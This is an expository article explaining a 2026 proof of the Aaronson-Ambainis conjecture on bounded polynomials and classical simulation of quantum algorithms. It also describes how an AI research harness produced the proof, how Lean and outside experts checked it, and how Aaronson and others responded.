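Qipeng Liu and Saachi Mutreja worked on the same problem independently in *Parallel quantum advantage with limited adaptivity requires structure* (2026). According to Blanc and colleagues, Liu and Mutreja first found a polynomial simulation for one-round algorithms. The simulation also covers algorithms that make up to about log T/log log T single queries, one after another, before a final batch of T.

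Their proof uses a "dense indistinguishability conjecture", which they proved for these algorithms and showed would imply the simulation conjecture. *QMA vs. QCMA and Pseudorandomness* (2024) discusses a conjecture of this kind, first formulated by Guo, Li, Liu and Zhang. Roughly, a distribution on strings is dense if no group of bits is too predictable. Such a distribution can be far from uniform, but the conjecture is that a quantum algorithm with few queries can't distinguish it from the uniform distribution.

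After the two groups had exchanged the statements of their theorems, Liu and Mutreja extended their result to k rounds. Escudero Gutiérrez, Saucedo and Palazuelos (2026), in *Optimal inequalities for completely bounded polynomials*, give their bound as

(kT/(ε√δ))^O(4^k).

This is also polynomial for fixed k, but the exponent grows much faster. For five rounds, 4^k is already 1,024.

Escudero Gutiérrez and colleagues have their own simulation for some one-round algorithms. An amplitude of such an algorithm is a weighted sum of products of bits, each bit being -1 or 1, with one product for each list of positions that the batch might query. The amplitude would still be at most 1 in absolute value if the sign of each product could be chosen separately. Choosing each sign to match its coefficient shows that the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 1.

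Suppose that the algorithm ends by measuring all its qubits and answers yes on r of the possible outcomes. The acceptance probability is then a sum of r squared amplitudes, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most r. A classical algorithm can pick products at random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their coefficients, and average their values. Up to a constant factor, it needs

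T × r^2 × log(1/δ) / ε^2

queries, and it can choose all of them in advance. In this case δ is the probability that the classical algorithm's random choices lead to a bad estimate.

Unlike the other simulations, this one works on every input, so it applies even to problems with a strict promise. It is consistent with Simon's exponential speedup, but it implies that r must be exponentially large in any fast one-round algorithm for Simon's problem. The argument fails with a second round, because two queries made one after the other can produce Forrelation as an amplitude, and the absolute values of Forrelation's coefficients add up to √(n/2), or about 700 for a million bits.

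The same paper improves the simulation of algorithms that query T separate blocks of the input once each, in up to T rounds. Escudero Gutiérrez and colleagues proved that for each amplitude of such an algorithm, the square roots of the influences add up to at most T. Few bits can therefore have much influence, so a classical algorithm can read all of those at once and ignore the rest. This takes about T^2/(ε^2 × δ) queries, compared with T^3/(ε^4 × δ^3) before. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, the count falls from about 10 billion to 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The address function rules out the same approach for bounded polynomials in general, as it did for the four-step derivation.

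### Comparison with the full theorem

Turturean's theorem gives a simulation with (4T)^8/(ε^14 × δ^8) queries, however many rounds the quantum algorithm uses. It therefore covers the sequential algorithms that the direct approach could not handle. Even for algorithms with a fixed number of rounds, it gives a better bound than the direct approach when that number is large enough, unless δ is very small.

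The round-limited bound of Blanc and colleagues grows more slowly than the full theorem's as δ, the fraction of strings on which the simulation may fail, shrinks. If δ is 10^-30, the factor 1/δ^8 in the full theorem is 10^240. The round-limited bound contains only a power of log(1/δ), and log(1/δ) is about 69. For a fixed number of rounds, δ can therefore be exponentially small without making the bound too large. Extending a result from most questions about a random oracle to all of them requires a δ this small.

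Influences can't give such a bound. For example, an algorithm might read 20 bits and answer yes only if all of them are 1. It answers yes on about one string in a million, and each bit has an influence of only about two in a million, but a query weight of 1 because the algorithm always reads all 20 bits. Blanc and colleagues therefore also stated a stronger form of their conjecture, in which the guaranteed query weight shrinks only with a power of log(1/b) instead of a power of 1/b. Turturean's theorem implies the original form but not the stronger one.

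## How does the 2026 proof work?

Turturean proved that every bounded polynomial p of degree d ≥ 1 has a bit i with

Inf_i(p) ≥ 0.0025 × Var(p)^(5/2) / d^6 ≥ (Var(p)/d)^7.

The second inequality only simplifies the bound. Since Var(p) is at most 1/4, Var(p)^(5/2)/d^6 is at least 128 × (Var(p)/d)^6. Multiplying by 0.0025 gives about 0.32 × (Var(p)/d)^6, which is at least (Var(p)/d)^7 because Var(p)/d is at most 1/4.

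Blanc and colleagues present the proof from the top down. They first replace p with a Boolean-valued function, then compare pairs of strings on which that function takes different values, and end with a question about matching strings of bits to one another, which they answer using a determinant.

### Degree enters only once

The proof uses low degree only through Agarwal and Ben-David's bound of about 2.5d^2 on the cost of fractional certificates. Turturean shows that if a function has a certificate of total weight at most K at every string, then some bit has influence at least

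0.12 × Var(p)^(5/2) / K^3,

even if the values of p don't lie between 0 and 1. Since K is proportional to d^2, the K^3 turns into d^6.

If every certificate has low total weight, it is plausible that some bit must be influential. When a Boolean-valued function equals 1 on one string and 0 on another, the certificates for the two strings must both put weight on a common bit where the strings differ. Otherwise, the function would have to equal both 0 and 1 on some mixture of the two strings. Certificates with low total weight can't spread it over a huge number of bits and still overlap in this way for every such pair. The hard part is turning this into a bound on the influence of a single bit.

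### The certificate-influence inequality

Let f be a Boolean-valued function that isn't constant, and choose a fractional certificate for f at every string x. Write c(x) for its cost, meaning its total weight. The inequality involves two averages over all strings:

- A1 is the average of 1/c(x), with strings where f(x) = 0 counted as 0.
- A0 is the average of 1/c(x), with strings where f(x) = 1 counted as 0.

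Some bit then has influence at least 4 × A1 × A0.

The AND of two bits, which equals 1 only at 11, is a small test of the inequality. The smallest certificate at 11 has size 2, so A1 is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. At the other three strings the smallest certificate has size 1, so A0 is 3/4. The inequality therefore guarantees that some bit has influence at least 4 × 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/8, and both bits have influence 1/2. For a function that copies its first bit, the smallest certificate always has size 1 and both averages are 1/2, so the guaranteed influence is 1, which equals the first bit's influence.

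The inequality can also be stated geometrically, because the reciprocal of the smallest total weight of a fractional certificate at x equals the maximum-norm distance from x to the convex hull of the strings where f has the other value. Lovett and Zhang had conjectured that large distances of this kind, measured from only one side, imply an influential bit. The new inequality uses the product of the average distances from both sides.

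The bound avoids the tribes counterexample because it depends on both A0 and A1. With 1,024 tribes of ten bits each, the strings where the function equals 1 have 10-bit certificates, so A1 is at least 0.063. A one-sided version would multiply this by 4 and by 0.37, the share of strings where the function equals 0, and so guarantee an influence of 0.09, more than a hundred times the true value of 0.0007. The two-sided bound uses A0 in place of 0.37. Certificates at the strings where the function equals 0 have 1,024 bits, so A0 is only 0.00036 and the guaranteed influence is 0.00009, which is below the true value.

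A weaker bound that also uses both sides, but with the largest certificate costs in place of the averages, already follows from the decision tree theorem of 2005. Blanc and colleagues say that the averaging is new and that they had not seen it before, even for ordinary certificates.

Averaging, rather than using the largest certificate size, can give a much stronger bound. Suppose f equals 1 if the first bit is 1 or if all of the other 100 bits are 1, and equals 0 otherwise. At the string whose first bit is 0 and whose other bits are all 1, flipping any of those 100 bits changes f, so every certificate has size at least 100. A lower bound on influence based on the largest size is therefore at most 0.01. But this string is only one of 2^101 and barely affects the averages, so the inequality gives a lower bound of nearly 0.5. The first bit's true influence is almost 1.

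### Cutting the polynomial at a threshold

To apply the inequality to a bounded polynomial p, choose a threshold t and let p_t(x) equal 1 if p(x) > t and 0 otherwise. Dividing all the weights of a certificate for p at x by |p(x) - t| gives a certificate for p_t at x. If p_t has different values at x and y, then p(x) and p(y) are on opposite sides of t, so they differ by at least |p(x) - t|. The original weights on the bits where x and y differ then add up to at least |p(x) - t|, so the new weights on those bits add up to at least 1.

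These new certificates have very high costs at strings where p(x) is close to t. For example, the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x4 + 0.2x1x2 + 0.1x3 has certificates of cost at most 1 everywhere. If it is cut at t = 0.399, the string 1110, where its value is 0.4, is only 0.001 above the threshold, so the new certificate there has cost 1,000. Because of this one string, a bound that used the largest costs would guarantee an influence of only about 0.0001. The inequality instead averages the reciprocals of the costs, so the string contributes almost nothing and the guaranteed influence is 0.06.

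With four bits, one could move the threshold out of the way. With many bits, the values of p may be packed so densely that every threshold has some strings extremely close to it. A worst-case bound is then useless, while an average works as long as most strings are not too close. (A version with median costs would be enough too, but Blanc and colleagues know of no much simpler proof for it.)

In terms of p, the inequality says that some bit has influence on p_t of at least

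4 × (average amount by which p exceeds t) × (average amount by which p falls short of t) / K^2.

Let σ be the average distance of p from its mean. For a bounded polynomial, σ is at least Var(p). If t is within σ/4 of the mean, both averages in the formula are at least σ/4, so some bit has influence at least σ^2/(4K^2) on p_t.

The proof must still show that this bit also matters for p. Flipping a bit can move p across the threshold t while barely changing its value. For example, cutting the average of many bits at 1/2 gives the majority function, whose output can change when the average changes only slightly. Such small changes can matter only if many strings have values very close to t, which a random threshold usually avoids. If t is uniform in the allowed range, p(x) lies between t and t + θ with probability at most 2θ/σ. Any other flip that crosses the threshold must change p by more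 than θ, which happens with probability at most Inf_i(p)/θ^2.

With the best choice of θ, Blanc and colleagues obtain an influence of at least a constant times Var(p)^8/d^12. This bound already proves the conjecture, assuming the certificate-influence inequality.

### Comparing pairs of strings

The certificate-influence inequality follows from one about pairs. Let f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0. For each bit where x and y differ, multiply its weight in the certificate at x by its weight in the certificate at y, and add up the products. The result is the overlap of x and y. The all-pairs inequality states that the influences of all the bits add up to at least

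4 × (the average of 1/overlap over independent random strings x and y),

where pairs without f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0 count as 0.

For ordinary certificates, with weights of 0 and 1, the overlap is always at least 1, because the two certificates must share a bit on which x and y differ. The inequality then follows from the Poincaré inequality, in which each pair counts as 1. The same happens for the AND of two bits, where the string 11 has overlap 1 with each of the other three strings. The right-hand side is therefore 4 × 3/16 = 3/4, and the two influences add up to 1.

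Fractional certificates can overlap much less. For the majority function on 101 bits, the certificates at the all-ones and all-zeros strings put weight 1/51 on every bit. Their overlap is 101/51^2, or about 0.039, so this pair counts as about 26 instead of 1. The main difficulty is proving the inequality with these larger contributions.

The all-pairs inequality bounds the sum of the influences, which could be large even if every influence is tiny. The proof therefore uses a version that assigns each bit i a positive factor w_i, multiplies the products in the overlap by w_i, and divides the influences on the other side by w_i.

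The right choice of factors is easiest to see if the weights in every certificate add up to exactly K. Let a_i be the average weight of bit i in the certificates at strings where f = 1, and b_i the average weight where f = 0. Each set of averages then adds up to K. Set w_i = 1/a_i, and let M be the largest influence.

1. The sum of Inf_i(f)/w_i is at most M times the sum of the a_i, which is M × K.
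2. The weighted overlap of a random pair is on average at most the sum of w_i × a_i × b_i. This is the sum of the b_i, or K.
3. An average of reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at least 4Var(f)/K.

Therefore M is at least 4Var(f)/K^2. If the costs vary, the third step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality instead, which leads to the product of A1 and A0.

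### The routing lemma

The all-pairs inequality comes from the routing lemma, which is about paths between strings. Let f(x) = 1, and call a set T of bits safe at x if flipping any subset of them in x leaves f equal to 1. Take a second string y with f(y) = 0 and a safe set T that contains only bits where x and y differ. By the lemma, a string z with f(z) = 1 can be reached from y by flipping only bits outside T on which x and y differ. These paths can be chosen for all such pairs at once so that, for random x and y and every bit i, the probability that f(x) = 1, f(y) = 0 and the path from y to z flips bit i is at most Inf_i(f)/4.

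Flipping the bits of T in x gives one possible z, because f is still 1 there and the string agrees with y on T. But this z may be far from y, so the routes might use some bits much too often.

Even without safe sets, the lemma strengthens the Poincaré inequality. Summing its bound over all bits shows that the average number of flips is at most a quarter of the total influence, where a pair counts as 0 unless f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0. The Poincaré inequality gives the same bound but counts each route between such a pair as 1, however many flips it has.

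The proof uses the safe sets to force the routes to be long. Let τ be the overlap of x and y, and let T be the set of bits where x and y differ and whose weight in y's certificate is more than τ.

1. If the bits in T had total weight 1 or more in x's certificate, they would contribute more than τ to the overlap, which is impossible. Their total weight is therefore less than 1, so no combination of flips in T can change f(x), and T is safe.
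2. The routing lemma gives a route from y to a string z with f(z) = 1 that avoids T.
3. This route changes the value of f, so the bits it flips have total weight at least 1 in y's certificate. None of them weighs more than τ, so there are at least 1/τ of them.

The average of 1/overlap is therefore at most the average number of flips, which is at most a quarter of the total influence. This is the all-pairs inequality. The weighted version has the same proof, except that flipping bit i counts as length 1/w_i.

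### From pairs to a matching

Any two strings x and y are opposite corners of exactly one subcube, in which the bits where they differ are free and the others are fixed. It is therefore enough to prove the bound for opposite corners of each subcube and then average over the subcubes. Two random strings differ in a given bit with probability 1/2, so averaging halves the bound from Inf_i(f)/2 for opposite corners to Inf_i(f)/4 for all pairs.

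Let A be the set of strings where f = 1, and choose a safe set T(x) for each x in A. Turturean proves that there is a one-to-one matching of A with itself, sending each x to a string π(x) in A, with two properties:

- π(x) differs from x in every bit of T(x).
- For every bit i, the number of strings x that agree with π(x) in bit i is at most the number of strings in A that leave A when bit i is flipped.

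The opposite corner of x differs from x in every bit, so a route from that corner to π(x) flips exactly the bits where π(x) agrees with x. The first property keeps the route away from T(x), and the second limits how often the routes use each bit.

If all the safe sets are empty, a walk produces the matching. It starts at x and goes through the bits in order, flipping each one unless the flip would lead out of A. Each step permutes A, so no two walks end at the same string, and the number of skipped flips of bit i is exactly the number allowed.

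This walk can violate the first property. Let f be the OR of two bits, so that A contains 11, 10 and 01. Starting from 11, the walk flips bit 1, reaches 01 and has to skip bit 2. If T(11) contains bit 2, skipping it violates the property. Taking bit 2 first would fix this example, but sometimes neither order works for every string. Suppose f also has a third bit, which it ignores, and the safe set is {1} at 110 and {2} at 111. Then the walk fails at 111 if it takes bit 1 before bit 2, and at 110 if it takes bit 2 before bit 1.

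Blanc and colleagues report that some matchings with the second property can't be repaired, even with only three bits, so starting from an arbitrary matching of this kind may not work either.

### The determinant

Turturean solves this by considering all possible matchings together, with plus and minus signs. He gives each bit i its own variable s_i and forms a square table with a row and a column for each string in A. The entry in row x and column z is the product of the variables of the bits where x and z agree.

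For the OR of two bits, with s for bit 1 and t for bit 2, the table is:

| | 11 | 10 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11** | st | s | t |
| **10** | s | st | 1 |
| **01** | t | 1 | st |

The determinant is a sum over all one-to-one matchings of A with itself. Each matching contributes the product of its entries, with a plus or minus sign. A variable's exponent in this product is the number of strings that keep the corresponding bit, so low exponents are good.

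There are six matchings in the example, and three of them contribute st or -st. The two that move all three strings in a circle contribute st each, while the one that swaps 10 and 01 and leaves 11 in place contributes -st. After one cancellation, the determinant is

st - s^3t - st^3 + s^3t^3.

The lowest term is st, so one string keeps bit 1 and one keeps bit 2. The second property allows exactly this, because flipping bit 1 takes only 10 out of A and flipping bit 2 takes only 01 out.

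To include the safe sets, replace an entry with 0 if its matching would break the first property, that is, if x and z agree in some bit of T(x). The crucial fact is that this doesn't change the lowest terms of the determinant. Suppose T(11) = {2}. Subtracting t times the row of 10 from the row of 11 gives

0, s(1 - t^2), 0.

The two forbidden entries have vanished, and the remaining one has only been multiplied by 1 - t^2. This works because {2} is safe at 11, meaning that 10 has a row in the table. For a larger safe set, a similar combination of the rows for all its possible flips removes every forbidden entry.

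By these row operations, the two determinants are equal after multiplication by suitable polynomials, each with constant term 1. Multiplying by such a polynomial adds only terms of higher degree, so both determinants have the same lowest-degree terms. If the safe sets in the example are {2} at 11, {2} at 10 and {1} at 01, the only remaining matching is the circle from 11 to 10 to 01 and back to 11, which contributes st, as before.

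The same fact limits the exponents. Fix a bit i, and temporarily let the safe set at x be {i} if flipping bit i keeps x in A, and empty otherwise. Every permitted matching then flips bit i wherever the result stays in A, so the exponent of s_i is at most the number of strings that leave A when bit i is flipped. The lowest terms of the original determinant must satisfy this limit too. The same argument works for every bit, so these terms satisfy all the limits at once.

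Finally, the determinant can't be zero. Only the matching that leaves every string in place has a contribution of the highest possible degree, so nothing cancels it. The determinant therefore has a lowest term, which also appears in the determinant for the safe sets that the routing lemma requires. At least one matching must produce that term there, and that matching has both properties.

### What the proof owes to Reimer and to Kahn, Saks and Smyth

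Mathematicians already knew that a one-to-one matching with just the first property exists. Its existence is equivalent to the butterfly lemma, which David Reimer used to prove a conjecture that Jacob van den Berg and Harry Kesten had published in 1985. According to Reimer's theorem, the probability that two events happen for separate reasons, on disjoint sets of bits, is at most the product of their probabilities. For example, suppose both events are that a string of two random bits contains a 1, which has probability 3/4. They happen for separate reasons only if both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4, less than 3/4 × 3/4.

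The lemma is named after a picture of a butterfly. The body is the point reached from x by flipping all the bits in T(x). One wing is the subcube between x and the body, and the other is the subcube between the body and the corner opposite x. Reimer's proof also uses linear algebra, but its vectors are over the field with two elements, and it has no variables that record which bits a matching keeps. Turturean added the limit on each bit, which is needed to connect the lemma to influences.

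Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth had combined the butterfly lemma with certificates in their work on random oracles. Suppose every string in a set X or a set Y has a certificate of its membership. Their inequality says that the probability that two random strings x and y lie in X and Y respectively, and have certificates that don't contradict each other, is at most the probability that a single random string lies in both sets. In their proof, the certificates at two opposite corners of a subcube determine the wings of a butterfly, and a sum over all subcubes covers all pairs of strings. Turturean's proof follows the same plan with fractional certificates.

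The idea of cutting p at a threshold comes from Lovett and Zhang, whose plan used two thresholds, one on each side of the mean.

### Better exponents from all thresholds

The argument with one random threshold gives Var(p)^8/d^12. Turturean improves this by applying the all-pairs inequality at every threshold and integrating the results.

For a pair x, y with p(y) < p(x) and a threshold t between the two values, the proof divides the weights at x by p(x) - t and those at y by t - p(y). The pair's contribution is therefore (p(x) - t)(t - p(y)) divided by the overlap of the original certificates. Integrating the numerator over t from p(y) to p(x) gives (p(x) - p(y))^3/6.

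On the other side of the inequality, integrating the influence of bit i on p_t gives precisely the L1 influence of bit i on p. A flip that changes p from 0.2 to 0.7, for instance, crosses half of all the thresholds between 0 and 1. Crowded values no longer cause any loss, because a small change crosses correspondingly few thresholds. The result is a bit with L1 influence at least

Var(p)^(3/2) / (6K^2).

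The ordinary influence is at least the square of the L1 influence, so some bit has influence at least Var(p)^3/(36K^4), which is a constant times Var(p)^3/d^8.

A second idea avoids the loss from squaring. Let L be the sum of all the L1 influences, and call a bit light if its influence is less than 1.6 × Var(p)/L times its L1 influence. The influences of the light bits add up to at most 1.6 × Var(p), so averaging p over all values of these bits removes at most two fifths of its variance. The averaging doesn't raise the cost of the certificates or any L1 influence.

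The averaged function still has a bit whose L1 influence is at least a constant times Var(p)^(3/2)/K^2. That bit can't be light, because the averaged function doesn't depend on the light bits. Its ordinary influence on p is therefore at least 1.6 × Var(p)/L times its L1 influence, so the ordinary influence is at least a constant times Var(p)^(5/2)/(L × K^2). Since L and K are both at most proportional to d^2, this is at least a constant times Var(p)^(5/2)/d^6.

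The best published bounds on K and L, by Agarwal and Ben-David and by Filmus and colleagues, raise the factor 0.0025 in the theorem to about 0.02.

### A shorter proof for problems with a promise

On 10 November 2026 Huffstutler and colleagues published a second proof, which starts from quantum algorithms for problems with a promise. Suppose that the promise holds for a fraction δ of all strings, and that a quantum algorithm solves the problem with Q queries. They show that a deterministic classical algorithm can give the right answer on all but a fraction ε of the promised inputs with at most a constant times

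Q^6 / (εδ)^2

queries. Doubling Q multiplies this bound by 64, and halving ε multiplies it by 4, compared with 256 in both cases for the simulation based on the rounded exponent 7.

They complete the problem by choosing an answer for every string outside the promise. They want a completion that a classical algorithm can compute with few queries, and it may be wrong on a few promised inputs. To construct it, they start by giving each promised input a list of weights, one per bit. Each bit where a yes-input x and a no-input y differ contributes the smaller of its two weights, and these contributions must add up to at least 1 for every such pair. The lowest total weight per input that makes this possible is the classical adversary measure C, and Anshu, Ben-David and Kundu had shown that C is at most a constant times Q^2.

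The proof then has three steps:

1. For any string z, add up the weights of a yes-input on the bits where it differs from z, and let g(z) be the smallest such sum over all yes-inputs, or 1 if that is smaller. Then g is 0 on the yes-inputs and 1 on the no-inputs. Cutting it at a suitable threshold between 1/4 and 3/4 gives a completion G whose total influence is at most a constant times C. Multiplying the original weights by 4 turns them into certificates for G at the promised inputs.
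2. If the promised yes-inputs and no-inputs both make up a sizeable share of all strings, then G has an influential bit.
3. A classical algorithm reads that bit and repeats the search on the strings that remain possible. Every query uses up some of the total influence, as in Aaronson and Ambainis's simulation. The algorithm stops when all the remaining promised inputs have the same answer or when it reaches its limit, and then gives the more common answer.

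The proof borrows its second step from Turturean. Certificates for G are known to be small only at promised inputs and may be very large elsewhere. The certificate-influence inequality still applies, because leaving the other strings out of its two averages only lowers the bound. Huffstutler and colleagues use a special case in which some bit has influence at least δ0 × δ1/(γ0 × γ1). Here δ0 and δ1 are the shares of all strings that are promised no-inputs and yes-inputs, and γ0 and γ1 are the largest certificate sizes among them. They prove this case themselves, also using the lowest terms of a determinant.

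An appendix derives the conjecture about polynomials from the second, shorter proof. Given a bounded polynomial p of degree d, the problem is to decide whether p(x) is above or below the mean of p, with the promise that it differs from the mean by at least Var(p)/4. The second proof provides a decision tree of depth at most a constant times d^6/Var(p)^5 that is correct on most inputs that satisfy the promise. A more general form of the 2005 theorem implies that a function correlated with the output of a shallow tree has an influential bit. For p, that bit's influence is at least a constant times Var(p)^12/d^12. The second proof gives a better simulation for problems with a promise, but a weaker bound for polynomials.

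### How far the bounds could improve

Nobody knows the best exponents. The average of n bits shows that the power of the variance must be at least 2, and Turturean's theorem has 5/2. The power of the degree must be at least 1, and Turturean's theorem has 6. This lower limit comes from the tribes function, which has degree n and variance close to 1/4 but influences of only about (log n)/n.

For the average of a million bits, every influence is 10^-12. Even with the minimum certificate cost, which is 1, the method guarantees an influence of only about 4 × 10^-18. The certificates can't be improved in this example, so the loss must occur in the later step from certificates to influences. For n bits, the loss grows like √n, as does the ratio of Var(p)^2 to Var(p)^(5/2).

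Turturean asks whether a function with certificates of cost at most K always has a bit with influence at least a constant times Var(p)^2/K^2. A positive answer would improve the bound for polynomials to Var(p)^2/d^4. The answer is yes for Boolean-valued functions, because the certificate-influence inequality directly gives a bit with influence at least 4Var(f)/K^2.

The other main question, which Turturean raises, is how to construct the matching directly. The determinant shows that a suitable matching exists, because some term survives the cancellation, but it gives no rule for deciding where a particular string should go. The walk that flips one bit at a time is such a rule when there are no safe sets, but nobody has found one that works when there are.

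## How was the proof found, checked and received?

The proof came from Physical Superintelligence, a startup that Matt Pines, Alex Klokus and Alexander Wissner-Gross launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 1 September 2026. Its launch statement described a physics laboratory staffed by "virtual physicists", whose task would be to discover new laws of the universe (Physical Superintelligence, 2026). On 6 November, however, the company announced a theorem of pure mathematics. By then the proof had passed a check by a proof assistant, and outside specialists were already reading it.

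### The run

Turturean discloses at the start of the paper that AI models produced its mathematical statements. Turturean scoped the problem, built a research harness (software that organizes the work of several copies of a model) and ran it on PSI's infrastructure. The harness used a non-public Anthropic model, which Turturean doesn't name but Aaronson calls an internal version of Claude. The copies searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another's work and communication.

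According to the timeline in the paper's appendix, the model instances started from two results in the literature, Reimer's inequality with its butterfly lemma and the "dual" inequality of Kahn, Saks and Smyth. They brought these in before proposing any of the main statements, then decided to look for a version of the inequalities for fractional certificates. If this account is complete, the models chose the approach themselves.

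The timeline also gives the order in which the instances proposed the main statements and methods, and the order in which they first wrote down proofs, as far as Turturean could reconstruct it. Proofs that they wrote down together share a number.

| Statement or method | Order proposed | Order proved |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-influence inequality | 1 | 3 |
| Integration over all thresholds | 2 | 6 |
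| All-pairs inequality, for opposite corners only | 3 | 1 |
| All-pairs inequality | 4 | 3 |
| Bound on the total length of the routes | 5 | 1 |
| Matching | 6 | 3 |
| Averaging over the light bits | 7 | 7 |

The proposals mostly started near the goal and worked back to the results it depends on. The certificate-influence inequality, which already gives an influential bit for Boolean-valued functions, was proposed first, and the matching that everything else depends on was proposed sixth. The instances began by proving more basic results, the inequality for opposite corners and the bound on the routes. They proved that bound before the matching, although it is a corollary of the matching in the finished paper.

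The first proposal turned out to be unnecessary. The final proof goes straight from the all-pairs inequality to the integration over thresholds, without the certificate-influence inequality. Blanc and colleagues still use that inequality to explain the proof, because it makes the argument easier to follow with a single threshold.

The instances wrote the first complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean then accepted it. The proof guaranteed that some variable has influence at least about 8 × 10^-9 × Var(p)^8/d^12. This implies the simpler bound (Var(p)/d)^C with C = 22. The power of d accounts for 12 of the 22, and the other ten only make up for the tiny constant.

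Turturean and PSI then set the system to work on related open problems, and it improved the theorem during that work. It lowered C to 11 by integrating over all thresholds, an idea from early in the run, and then to 7 by averaging over the light bits. Lean accepted both versions.

These improvements greatly lower the bound on the number of classical queries needed to simulate a quantum algorithm. For a single quantum query, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the bound is about 7 × 10^80 with the exponent 22, about 2 × 10^41 with 11, and 6.6 × 10^26 with 7.

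The timeline doesn't include the number of instances or the amount of computing used, so the three days are a poor guide to how much work the search took. PSI told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before announcing it, which means the run must have produced it by October.

An AI also wrote the first draft of the paper. Turturean prompted an instance of a non-public Anthropic model to write up the results, reviewed and edited the draft, and takes responsibility for its correctness.

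### What Lean checked

To check a proof in Lean, someone has to write the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then tests each step against fixed logical rules. The result does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether anyone finds it convincing. The formal proof is in a public repository, so anyone can run the check again.

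The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the intended one. A small mistake in the statement can make it far easier to prove. For example, suppose the formal definition of a bounded polynomial required values between 0 and 1 at all real inputs, not only on strings of bits. Only constant polynomials meet that condition, so the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would still accept it.

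The formal statement could also have the quantifiers in the wrong order. The conjecture requires one exponent C that works for every number of bits n. If C could depend on n, the Poincaré inequality would be enough to prove the statement, because 4Var(p)/n is larger than (Var(p)/d)^C once C is large enough for the given n.

A reader therefore has to compare the formal statement with the conjecture. Turturean makes this fairly easy by quoting Aaronson and Ambainis's original wording and then proving a version in the same notation, with the fixed exponent 7 in place of their O(1). This rules out the trap with the quantifiers. The reader still has to check a few short definitions (degree, boundedness, variance and influence) and make sure that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions, which Lean can help with by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on.

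The physicist Phiala Shanahan commented on the formalization before publication. The formalization covers the theorem about polynomials both for values between -1 and 1 and for values between 0 and 1. Turturean doesn't list the consequences for quantum algorithms among the formalized results. Those consequences follow from proofs by Beals and colleagues and by Aaronson and Ambainis, which specialists have known for many years.

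### The human readers

Jim Halverson of PSI audited the proof and commented on a draft. This was an internal check, since Aaronson describes Halverson and Turturean as the two leaders of the effort.

The main outside readers were Blanc, of MIT, and Docter, Strassle and Tan, of Stanford. They were well prepared, because in August they had proved the simulation conjecture for a fixed number of rounds. Aaronson put them in touch with PSI, which shared the proof with them and suggested that they write an exposition. Their exposition is dated 10 November, but Aaronson linked to a version of it on 8 November.

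Blanc and colleagues disclose that they used Anthropic's public models while working on the exposition. They received no payment from Anthropic or PSI and don't intend to publish the text in a journal or at a conference. Turturean and PSI, in announcing the proof, quoted the four as calling it a "huge result" and saying that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way."

The exposition is better evidence than the praise in the announcement, because companies pick favourable quotations for announcements. It reorganizes the argument, connects each step to earlier work, and gives a proof of the full conjecture. It leaves out the later improvements to keep the text short, so its bound has the same powers as the one in the run's first complete proof, Var(p)^8/d^12.

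Each kind of checking can also catch errors that the other misses. Human readers can overlook a faulty lemma, as they did in 2019, but Lean would reject it. Lean would accept a theorem with a badly chosen definition, but people who set out to prove the conjecture in its usual form would probably notice the problem.

The second proof offers some further reassurance, because Huffstutler and colleagues re-proved the part of Turturean's work that they needed rather than only citing it. Ashley Montanaro, who had proved a special case of the conjecture in 2012, asked whether their argument would cover the full statement, and they answered in an appendix on polynomials.

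### Aaronson's response

Aaronson wrote about the proof on 8 November, before he had understood it. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had already gone over it and understood it. He didn't count himself among them, remarking that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. By contrast, when he endorsed Keller and Klein's proof in 2019, he had relied partly on his own reading of it.

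Aaronson did not know how much the harness had contributed compared with the model. This matters for judging the achievement because PSI built the harness and Anthropic built the model. One way to find out would be to give the same model the same problem without the harness, but Turturean's disclosure and timeline include no such comparison.

Aaronson was also surprised that OpenAI had not proved the conjecture first. On 6 October OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, he reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was not among them, although Aaronson considered it one of the last problems in quantum query complexity that everyone agreed was central. He assumed that OpenAI must have tried it, and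 wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems its models had solved. His assumption was a guess, and the conjecture's absence from the release is weak evidence about its difficulty.

The two announcements also differed in how well people understood the proofs at the time. Some of OpenAI's results came with Lean certificates, but Aaronson wrote the day after their release that apparently nobody yet understood almost any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without help from an AI. PSI had only one theorem to explain and had found people to explain it before its announcement.

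In his November post, Aaronson thought it very likely that people would have proved the conjecture themselves, given some more years. The experience of Huffstutler and colleagues gives this some support. They had explored their own route for four months with the help of ChatGPT 5.6 and 6, and had found ideas similar to those in their eventual proof. The only ingredient they lacked was something like the certificate inequality, which Turturean's paper supplied, but that was the hardest part of the 2026 proof. And since they were already working with AI, a success would not have settled whether people could have proved the conjecture alone.

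Aaronson said he had mixed feelings. He was satisfied that the conjecture was true, awestruck by what AI could now do, and disappointed that humans hadn't proved it first. He was also tired, and wondered when anyone would have time to digest the solutions to old problems that were arriving so quickly. He ended by congratulating Turturean, Halverson, PSI and Claude.

### "The dream of quantum supremacy is dead"

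Some people took the theorem as bad news for quantum computers in general. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told his 137,000 followers on X that it meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead." Quantum supremacy usually means that a quantum computer performs a task out of reach for any ordinary computer. Montanaro pointed out such misunderstandings, and Aaronson answered Domingos in his post.

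Aaronson answered that the theorem rules out only one type of quantum supremacy, for yes-or-no problems relative to random oracles, and that he and Ambainis had conjectured all along that this type didn't exist. The theorem doesn't affect any of the advantages they did expect, including Shor's algorithm and the simulation of physics and chemistry. He thought Domingos knew this or could easily have found it out, and called the post intellectually dishonest. He later added a short summary for non-specialists at the top of his own post, explaining that the result doesn't rule out quantum supremacy in general or change how anyone builds quantum computers.

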